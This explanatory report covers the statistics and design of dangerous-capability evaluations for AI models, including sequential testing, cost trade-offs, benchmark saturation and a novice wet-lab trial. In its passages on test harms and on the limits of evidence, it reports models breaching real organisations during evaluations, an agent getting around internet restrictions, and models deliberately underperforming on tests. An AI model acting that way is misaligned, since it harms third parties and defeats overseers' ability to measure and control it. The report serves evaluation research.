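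The best first check therefore depends on the evaluator's goal. A developer who expects to certify absence should start with B, and a red team that wants to demonstrate danger should start with A. An evaluator with no preferred outcome can compare average costs. If P is now the chance, before testing, that the model has the capability, using only A costs about 90(1 − P) + 20P on average, and using only B costs about 60(1 − P) + 33P. A is cheaper on average only if P is above roughly 70%.

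This is consistent with the q1/c rule, which puts A before B in any plan that contains both, since 0.05/1 is greater than 0.9/30. The rule gives the best order for a fixed set of checks, while the evidence ratio is for choosing which checks to include. Here, two runs of B meet the requirement without A.

Ranking tests by evidence per unit of cost works best when the plan contains many runs, because an evaluator cannot do a fraction of one. If the required factor were 11 instead of 100, one run of B would fall just short, and a second would raise the total cost to 60 units. Using A alone would cost 47 units. The cheapest plan combines one run of B with two of A and costs 32 units.

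When the evidence only just meets the L × O requirement, release and delay have equal expected losses, so further tests can still be worth running. Suppose that the odds started even, a needless delay costs 1,000 units and clearing a dangerous model costs 100,000. After two failed runs of B, the chance of danger is 1 in 101, so release still carries an expected loss of about 990 units. A third failed run would reduce that loss to about 100 units and a fourth to about 10, and each run costs 30. A fifth could save at most 10 units, so it isn't worth running. Because errors cost so much more than tests in this example, the evaluator should plan for four runs of B, twice the minimum that L × O requires for release.

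### Chernoff's sequential design

In the example, the better check depends on whether the model has the capability, which the evaluator doesn't yet know. The statistician Herman Chernoff proposed a general way to handle this problem in his 1959 paper *Sequential Design of Experiments* (reprinted in 1992). The paper starts from the observation that scientists' early experiments are usually tentative, and that their view of the underlying theory becomes more definite as data come in.

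*Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) describes Chernoff's procedure. The experimenter finds the hypothesis that currently looks most likely, picks the experiment that best separates it from the alternatives, updates the probabilities with the result, and chooses again. Testing stops when the expected loss from a wrong verdict has fallen to about the cost of one more observation. In the example above, that happens after four runs of B.

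"Best separates" has an exact meaning. For each experiment, Chernoff uses the average number of bits by which one trial moves the odds towards the truth, a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler information. A check that ends in success or failure has two such averages, one for each possible truth:

if the model lacks the capability: (1 − q0) log2[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)] + q0 log2(q0/q1)

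if the model has it: q1 log2(q1/q0) + (1 − q1) log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]

In each line, the first term is the contribution of the result that points the right way, and the second, negative term is the contribution of the misleading result. If q0 is zero, the upper line reduces to the evidence per trial used so far.

False positives can change the choice between the two checks. Suppose software grades A and wrongly reports a success in 1 of 1,000 trials, while experts judge B and wrongly report a success in 1 of 20. The costs and sensitivities stay the same.

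| Average evidence per unit of cost | Check A | Check B |
|---|---|---|
| If the model lacks the capability | 0.067 bits | 0.096 bits |
| If the model has the capability | 0.213 bits | 0.114 bits |

An evaluator who starts at even odds that the model has the capability might run B first. If the model fails, the odds drop to about 1 to 9.5. The model now probably lacks the capability, so the evaluator runs B again. If the model instead succeeds on the first run, the odds rise to 18 to 1, and the evaluator switches to A, where a success would multiply the odds by another 50.

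The switch depends heavily on the false-positive rates. If B's rate were also one in 1,000, B would provide more evidence per unit of cost in both cases, with 0.110 bits if the model lacks the capability and 0.283 if it has it. As the rates for both checks approach zero, the choice changes again. A single success then nearly settles the matter, so the ranking for a capable model approaches the q1/c order, which favors the check with the lowest expected cost per success. At exactly zero, the lower formula becomes infinite. Chernoff's theory excludes that case, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) makes this explicit by restating his bound for finite values only. The costs in the two-check example follow directly from the probabilities and do not depend on the theory.

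According to Chernoff's *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973), the design is optimal as the cost of an observation shrinks towards zero. In that limit, any procedure that does better when one hypothesis is true must do worse by an order of magnitude when some other hypothesis is true. This result concerns long experiments, and Chernoff admits that the approach is very coarse for moderate sample sizes, because it gives a guess based on a few observations as much weight as one based on many.

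He reports simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot of two small problems, finding the odd coin in a group and putting three populations in order. At error rates of about 5%, a method by Box and Hill needed fewer observations than Chernoff's design. Their method picks the experiment likely to reduce overall uncertainty the most, whichever hypothesis is ahead. In the early stages, Chernoff's design could get stuck on experiments that revealed little.

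Evaluators of AI models can usually run only a few expensive trials, so this weakness matters to them. Naghshvar and Javidi propose a two-phase remedy. The experimenter starts with experiments that together distinguish every pair of hypotheses, and focuses on testing the most likely one only after reaching a set level of confidence. A developer would start with a mixture of checks and, once early results suggest the capability is absent, concentrate on those that best confirm its absence. Choosing each check based on earlier results also complicates the error guarantee, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators can preserve one.

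### Adding unequal costs

Chernoff's original procedure assumes that every experiment costs the same, so it can be wasteful when costs differ. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) gives an example in which an observer looks for faults in several processes and each inspection has a cost. Chernoff's test always inspects all of them because that gives the most information per step, so it finishes quickly but at a high total cost. An evaluator who applied it unchanged to a choice between questions and human trials would tend to choose human trials every time.

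Chernoff's 1973 account covers unequal costs in one sentence, which recommends using information per unit of cost. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) traces designs with unequal costs back to work by Whittle in 1965. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli worked out a general version in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013). In their design, the experimenter maximises the average information per step divided by the average cost per step. The experimenter also occasionally picks an experiment at random, less and less often over time, so that a wrong early guess can't last.

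Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, prove what such a design costs. If δ is the error probability that the experimenter will accept, the expected total cost for small δ is close to

log2(1/δ) / (average information per trial / average cost per trial).

Reducing the accepted error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the cost of testing. No other method with the same error limit can cost less in the long run. The proof assumes that the experimenter knows exactly how likely each result is under each hypothesis.

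With only two hypotheses, the ratio is highest when the experimenter always uses the single check that gives the most information per unit of cost, so the simple ranking is correct. But dangerous capabilities often involve more than two hypotheses. A model might be able to break into systems through flaws in websites or through errors in how programs handle memory, and evaluators have to rule out both before claiming that it lacks the capability.

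Suppose check X covers websites and costs 1 unit, while check Y covers memory errors and costs 10. Each time the model fails a check, the evaluator gains one bit of evidence against the ability that check covers and none against the other. If the evaluator needs seven bits against each ability, seven failed runs of each check are enough, and they cost 77 units in total. A simple ranking by evidence per unit of cost would select only X, which gives ten times as much as Y, and would never produce evidence about memory errors.

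A more careful rule can also go wrong if it averages each check's ratio of bits to cost, instead of dividing the average information by the average cost. An evaluator might average those ratios over the plan and choose the mixture that makes the lower of the two averages as high as possible. Y yields only a tenth of a bit per unit of cost, so balancing the averages takes ten runs of Y for every run of X. To get seven bits about websites, the evaluator then runs X seven times and Y seventy times, for a total cost of 707 units.

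Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz's *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) calls the faulty rule "bit-per-buck" and compares it with other rules in simulations with 32 hypotheses and 16 experiments costing from 1 to 150. At the strictest error limits, the correct rule cost about 415 on average, Chernoff's original rule about 855, and bit-per-buck about 4,700. These were artificial problems with randomly drawn settings, so savings in AI evaluations may not be as large. But the same problem arises whenever a claim of absence covers several abilities, and an evaluator can avoid it by setting a required number of bits of evidence for each ability before comparing costs.

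### The cost of following up false positives

A check that sometimes gives false positives costs more than its trials alone, because someone has to investigate each apparent success. METR had to investigate the two models whose gains in its training experiment turned out to be noise. If investigating one apparent success costs v and always reveals whether it was genuine, a trial on a model without the capability costs c + q0·v on average.

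Investigating false positives adds most to the cost of cheap, insensitive checks, because the evaluator has to run so many of them. Suppose A and B keep their original costs, both give false positives in 2% of trials, and each investigation costs 100 units. A trial of A then costs 3 units on average instead of 1, so the 90 trials needed to certify absence cost 270. A trial of B costs 32 instead of 30, so the two trials needed cost 64.

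A also loses its advantage on a capable model. On average, such a model fails A 19 times before it genuinely succeeds. If 2% of those failures look like successes, investigating them adds 38 units. Reaching the genuine success then costs 58 units with A and about 34 with B. With either check, confirming the genuine success costs another 100 units.

Skipping the investigation would be worse for the developer, because an evaluator who took a false positive at face value would wrongly hold back a harmless model. Such a model has an 84% chance of producing at least one false positive over 90 trials of A and a 4% chance over two trials of B.

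Investigation costs also depend on whether the model is dangerous, since harmless and dangerous models set off different numbers of investigations. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) covers experiments whose cost varies with which hypothesis is true. An evaluator who expects the capability to be absent should rank checks using their cost on a harmless model, including the cost of investigating false alarms.

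### The rates that evaluators would have to measure

All these calculations need q1 and q0 for every check, and evaluators rarely have them. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. If developers seldom report even those counts for the model under test, outsiders have little chance of working out how sensitive the checks are.

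Rough estimates are often too imprecise to rank checks. In the two-check example, B certifies absence more cheaply than A only if A's sensitivity is below 7.4%. To find out whether it is 5% or 7.4%, an evaluator could run A on a positive control. Five successes in 100 runs would give a 95% interval from 1.6% to 11.3%, which is too wide to show which check is cheaper, and those runs would cost more than the 60-unit plan for B. Narrowing the margin to 2.4 percentage points would take over 300 runs.

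Expensive checks have the same problem, and they get fewer trials. Nine successes in ten control runs would suggest that B's sensitivity is 0.9, but the exact 95% interval starts at 0.55. If the sensitivity were 0.55, two failures would divide the odds by about 5 instead of 100. Dividing them by 100 would take six runs and cost 180 units, twice as much as A.

The sensitivity estimate for The Last Ones has a wide interval, so dividing the odds by 100 could take from 5 to about 65 failed runs instead of 13, and cost between $1,150 and about $15,000. A cautious evaluator would plan for the lowest sensitivity in the interval.

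Kaur points out that the false-positive rate, q0, is even harder to measure, because the evaluator needs models that are known to be acceptable and has to see how often the check wrongly reports a success on them. When no good estimate exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence for absence. If A's sensitivity is 0.05 and the evaluator knows only that its false-positive rate is below 4%, a failed trial is sure to provide at least 0.015 bits of evidence, a fifth of what it would provide if the false-positive rate were zero.

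Both rates depend on where the evaluator sets the boundary between having and lacking the capability. Chernoff notes that his theory breaks down when the two hypotheses touch, because no experiment can efficiently separate cases just on either side of the boundary. The 0.51 bits from a failed run of The Last Ones apply to a choice between a model that succeeds 30% of the time and one that never does. If the weaker model succeeds 29% of the time, the same failure provides 0.02 bits. Statisticians therefore leave an indifference zone between the hypotheses, a range of ability in which either verdict is acceptable. A developer would have to specify the width of that range in advance, and testing a model that falls inside it may cost a lot without producing a clear answer.

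Positive controls are easier to justify for a developer that uses the same checks on many models, since it can run the controls once for each check and spread the cost across the models. But it has to run them again whenever it changes the token budget, the tools or the grader.

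## The case for starting with hard, realistic tests

A test that reliably flags dangerous models stops being useful once models without the dangerous capability pass it too. A model that can't answer textbook biology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through making a pathogen, so a failure is reassuring. But a model that answers them all may still be unable to write a procedure that works in a particular laboratory, or to teach someone who has never held a pipette. Supporters of harder tests conclude that evaluators should start with tests so close to the real harm that a pass would justify costly action.

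Suppose a model able to guide a novice passes a biology quiz 99% of the time, and a knowledgeable but harmless model passes it 90% of the time. A failure multiplies the odds that the capability is absent by ten, or 3.3 bits of evidence, but the harmless model fails only 10% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 1.1, so the developer learns almost nothing from it.

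Developers can make the tests a little harder each time models pass, but someone can always object that the new test is still too easy. For example, a harmless virus may be easier to make than a dangerous one, and a professional laboratory may be easier to work in than an improvised one. An attacker also has to obtain materials and plan the attack. Each objection may be correct, but a developer who raises a new one after every pass never has to act, and a model could become dangerous before anyone runs a test that would persuade the doubters.

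The proposed remedy is to agree in advance on a result that would justify delaying a release, then build a test that could produce it. In biology, this might be an experiment that gives novices a budget, a basic laboratory and several months to make a harmless virus from start to finish. A randomly chosen half would also have an AI model to help.

METR (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after helping to run a smaller experiment of this kind. It argues that biology question sets could help rule out risk only while models did worse on them than experts. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around the start of 2025, quotes two researchers who share the worry. Lawrence Chan of METR says developers have implicitly relied on low scores to justify safety, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that arguments from inability would fail within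 a year. His prediction was too early and too broad. In September 2026, OpenAI could no longer argue that GPT-6 Astra lacked dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, but it still argued that the model fell short of the Critical level in biology.

Hard tests help because harmless models keep failing them, so evidence that the capability is absent can accumulate, and because a genuine success is close to conclusive evidence that it is present. But difficulty alone does not make a test informative, since a dangerous model may also fail a very hard test. A failed run of The Last Ones provides only 0.51 bits of evidence at the sensitivity estimated earlier.

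### Cheap tests that no longer separate models

Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, was difficult for the best AI models but became too easy for them within about a year. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks such scores, lists Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, at 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, at 55%. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, covers the 35 challenges that Anthropic could run and gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The two sources may score attempts differently, which could explain part of the jump from 55% to 89%. Even so, the test can't measure improvement beyond 100%, and Anthropic no longer considers it informative about its best models.

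Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tie on Cybench, but Mythos Preview got further on The Last Ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly reports that many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which hid that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

Models scored further below the maximum on harder tests. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3% on OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts allowed at each. On Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulated industrial control network, the best of the five models listed completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps, using up to 100 million tokens. But models have since solved both Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, and AISI expects cyber ranges without defences to stop distinguishing the most capable models. It plans to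 build ranges with active defenders.

In biology, test scores matter mainly in comparison with those of human experts. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, was released in July 2024. By September, Transformer reports, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by experts with internet access. However, GPT-6 Astra still missed OpenAI's threshold on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, so models have not saturated every version of these tests.

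A more realistic test can still be quick to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from real records of drug discovery and genomics work. An AI agent receives the records up to a point where the scientists had to make a decision, and has to choose the next step. Each answer is marked on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. Astra took a median of five minutes per task.

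But those low scores are weak evidence of inability. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it, so a user expert enough to give the hint might get the right answer. The benchmark is also a company's in-house test, and each agent attempted each task only once. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another test of this type, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because charts selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

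### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest anyone has come to the proposed biology experiment. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to attempt five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models.

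The tasks use harmless materials to model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core steps are keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no procedures, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

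Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the study, gives the rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
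| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Cell culture came closest, and its difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

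Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. With it, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and has an 85.5% probability of helping at all.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. Their median predictions for completing the core sequence were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Question sets would also have suggested a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than experts and than novices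 with only the internet.

### Why a non-significant result does not show that AI gives no help

A study can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it has too few successes to detect one. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. They calculate that, at that rate, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate to about 12.3%.

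This chance serves as the sensitivity, q1, in the evidence formula. With q1 = 0.36 and q0 = 0.05, the study's limit on false positives, a non-significant result provides log2(0.95/0.64), or 0.57 bits, of evidence against a doubling of the odds. That is only slightly more than one failed run of The Last Ones provides about network attack. The result provides 1.8 bits against a tripling of the odds, which the study had a 73% chance of detecting.

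People with AI did slightly worse in the study, which is lost when the result is reported only as "not significant". The observed counts are about 2.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds of completion, with the underlying completion rate set to its best-fitting value in each case. That raises the evidence to 1.2 bits, which is still modest.

To show that AI gives no important help, a developer would need to state the largest acceptable increase in success rates in advance and then obtain an interval entirely below it. For the core sequence, the ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval would meet a limit set at a threefold increase, but not one set at a 50% increase. By a standard approximation, a study would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting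 a doubling of the odds.

Forecasters seem to have read the result in much the same way. Parry and colleagues asked them, before and after the result, for the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered both times. When asked to imagine a repeat with a clear positive result, in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised the median to 0.7%. This supports the argument for realistic tests, since a pass on another question set would hardly have changed their forecasts that much.

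### Later models and the reasons for failure

Participants mainly used models from before August 2025. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. How far the result applies to later models depends on why the AI did not help more.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from transcripts of participants' conversations that novices failed partly because the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. 2026 models give better advice, so repeating the study with current models could well show a larger effect. Better advice might change little if the novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on practice.

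Users may also learn to get more help from the models. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image, although images of cells can help with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and having to do so would make success rarer in practice.

### Time and money

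METR reports that the study cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and that a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Creating a question set can cost as much. METR's figures are about $0.4 million for a leading virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a question set on every new model for very little money, but models tend to beat such sets within months, so the initial cost is spread over a shorter period. METR considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than the cost.

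Time is a harder constraint, because developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were working. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, which was too late for anyone to use the study to decide whether to release the models it tested.

METR therefore proposes running such studies about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every model. The studies would show whether the quick tests are still a good guide, and a developer could strengthen its safeguards if a study found more danger than expected. But this works only if the developer can still act after release. A developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) once it has published them. The realistic test for such a model has to come first, or at least before release.

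### When the test does the harm

A realistic hacking test gives a capable model tools and a reason to attack, so the model can harm outsiders if it isn't properly isolated. The breach of Hugging Face was one of several in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

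Testing slowed as a result. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused further training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A badly isolated test can therefore delay the evidence that other tests would have provided.

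The cost of a trial should include the expected damage as well as generation and grading. If a $230 run had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage, its expected cost would be $1,230. The chance is higher for models that can carry out attacks, so the danger is greatest where evaluators know least about the model. This is a reason to start with a well-isolated test even when a more realistic one would give more information per dollar.

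However, separating tasks and using harmless substitutes makes a test less realistic. Hong and colleagues kept the biological tasks separate, so that no participant carried materials from one step through to a finished virus, and used a virus that Active Site describes as easier to make than influenza. Those precautions were sensible, but they leave open whether a novice could complete the whole process with a dangerous pathogen.

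### What happens when all the effort goes to one level of difficulty

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to examine the choice to spend a whole testing budget on hard tests. The model places dangers on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and y is the true level that the best AI system has reached. Evaluators estimate y as the highest level at which any test has detected danger. The model assumes no false positives, so tests for levels above y never detect danger, and the estimate can be too low but never too high.

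The tests at each level u have a sensitivity r(u), which is a rate and not a probability like q1. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

If r is constant between x and y, this becomes exp(−r(y − x)). With r = 2, the chance that evaluators miss every danger in the top unit of the system's range is exp(−2), or 14%. With r = 0.1, it is 90%.

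Suppose a system counts as dangerous above level 5. The table compares three ways of testing, using a rate of 2 where evaluators concentrate their testing and 0.1 where they neglect it. The figures come from the formula and match the results Bova and colleagues report for these cases.

| | Thorough at all levels | Thorough only below 6 | Thorough only above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate when the true level is 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
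| Chance of having noticed the crossing by level 6 | 86% | 86% | 10% |
| Average estimate when the true level is 10 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| Chance of still having missed the crossing at level 10 | under 0.01% | 9% | 0.03% |

Evaluators who test thoroughly only above level 6 will almost certainly notice a very dangerous system. But when the system reaches the threshold at level 5, their average estimate is 1.1, so they get little warning. Developers need that warning because safeguards take months to build. Evaluators who concentrate below level 6 get the warning but lose track of the danger afterwards. If the threshold were at level 8, there would be an 82% chance that they still hadn't detected the crossing when the system reached level 10.

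Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests of more severe dangers. They also find that delay makes testing harder, because evaluators who start late have less time to build the same tests and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

The model is an illustration, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't lie on a single scale, and an AI model that deliberately underperforms could make tests less sensitive where they matter most. The simulations also assume that similar resources yield similar sensitivity at every level of severity. In biology, $1.9 million bought a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, while running an existing question set costs a few dollars. An evaluator who divides the money equally would therefore test severe dangers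 much less thoroughly than mild ones. Making the two comparable would require spending most of the budget on the hard tests.

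## The case that no affordable set of tests can show absence

Dividing a budget between easy and hard tests makes sense only if enough testing can show that a model lacks a capability. Some researchers doubt that any affordable amount can. One argument is that someone may later find a better way to draw out a capability the model fails to show today. Another is that ruling out a very low success rate takes more trials than anyone can pay for.

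### Successes set a lower bound, but failures set no upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues on conceptual grounds that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much. If it fails, further training, better tools or a new way of interacting with it might still lead it to succeed, and evaluators have no principled way of telling whether they have got its best performance.

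Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. Google researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding (software that supplies tools and organises the work) called Project Naptime, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The example still applies even though GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. Anyone who had reported 5% as the limit of its ability would have been wrong by a factor of 14, and more runs with the original scaffolding would not have revealed the mistake.

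A short calculation shows how much this weakens a clean record. Suppose there is a probability h that a capable model would fail every attempt, because the evaluators' method does not work on it. Otherwise it succeeds in each trial with probability q1. The chance that a capable model fails all n trials is then

h + (1 − h)(1 − q1)^n.

This never falls below h, so even an endless clean record can divide the odds of danger by at most 1/h. If h is 10%, the limit is a factor of 10, and the regulator who wanted to divide the odds by 100 cannot do so. With q1 at 0.3, the first ten failures divide the odds by 8. Further failures can only raise that factor towards 10, so the evaluator should spend the money on a different way of drawing out the capability. Kaur makes a related point about models that recognise a test. If a model decides once to hold back and applies that decision everywhere, all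 the results depend on it, and more results cannot overcome the limit.

The conceptual argument therefore limits how strong evidence of absence can be, but doesn't rule it out. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that nobody knows h. Evaluators could estimate it roughly by counting how often later work has overturned earlier findings of inability, though a new model might differ from the old ones in a way that makes the estimate wrong.

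Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of people misusing a model, which is what many of the developers' claims about biology and hacking concern. Evaluators only have to find better methods than attackers do, not the best possible ones, and they can have advantages such as fine-tuning the model or testing a version without safety training. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, and a state may be as skilled as the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or failed to draw out the models' best performance.

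They are less hopeful about ruling out dangers from a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that its evaluators never found. Fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability when people have examples to train on, such as known types of software flaw, but not when the ability is a kind of attack that no human has thought of. They also doubt that easier skills reliably give early warning of dangerous ones, because a single advance could produce both at once.

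An evaluator who accepts this argument in full would run the checks in descending order of q1/c, which minimizes the expected cost of reaching a success. Only successes would count as evidence, and each would mean that the developer must now act. A series of failures would show only that the evaluators had not yet found a reason to act.

### Software too reliable to test

The statistical argument predates language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test the kind of software that flies aircraft, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is about 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Showing with 95% confidence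 that the system meets the requirement takes about three times as long, and no failures can occur in that time.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the decline in failures from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. They estimated that one program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years.

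Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing faults improves a program more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. In their data from a command and control system, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. AI developers who correct each harmful response they find probably face the same pattern, because the most common ones appear first.

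Littlewood and Strigini did not think the requirements were absurd, because even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for complex software before using it, even by combining tests with evidence about how engineers had built it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

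Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. Testing takes less time if a system rarely receives inputs in use but testers can run them quickly. If a system handles one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. They warned that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

AI models fit this exception better than aircraft do. Evaluators can send a model thousands of requests at once, so money limits them more than time does, and grading the responses often costs more than generating them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and noticed a similar shift in ordinary software. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubt had moved to whether people could trust the test equipment and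 the "oracle", which judges each output. They stood by their main conclusion but said they had never set a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000. How strong a claim testers can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the funds.

### Kaur's boundary

Kaur's preprint of July 2026 applies this reasoning to AI models and calculates where the limit lies. It compares two possibilities. Either the model shows the harmful behaviour at a dangerous rate p, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. A clean record of n independent trials multiplies the odds of danger by

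[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 1 − rp is close to −rp. The logarithm of the whole expression is therefore close to −np(1 − r). To divide the odds by a factor F, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln F / [p(1 − r)].

If the evaluator can afford at most N trials, the same formula gives the lowest dangerous rate that a clean record can address:

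p_min ≈ ln F / [N(1 − r)].

Kaur sets the budget N at 100,000, assumes an acceptable model is half as harmful as a dangerous one (r = 0.5), and requires only that a clean record halve the odds that the model is dangerous (F = 2). The boundary is then 0.693/50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, no clean record within the budget can halve the odds.

The table gives the number of clean trials that Kaur calculates for three dangerous rates.

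| Purpose of the clean record | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Keep the chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The last row uses the zero-success bound, which involves no comparison with an acceptable model. All the figures assume independent trials and would be higher if the prompts were correlated.

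Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, and claims no mathematical novelty. Readers don't have to trust the source, because they can check the formulas by hand. The inputs are more open to dispute. For an evaluator who wants to divide the odds by 100 instead of halving them, the boundary is 9 in 100,000. If an acceptable model never shows the behaviour, r is zero and Kaur's boundary halves to 0.7 in 100,000. An r of zero suits a claim that a model lacks an ability, while 0.5 suits a developer's claim to have halved the rate of harmful responses.

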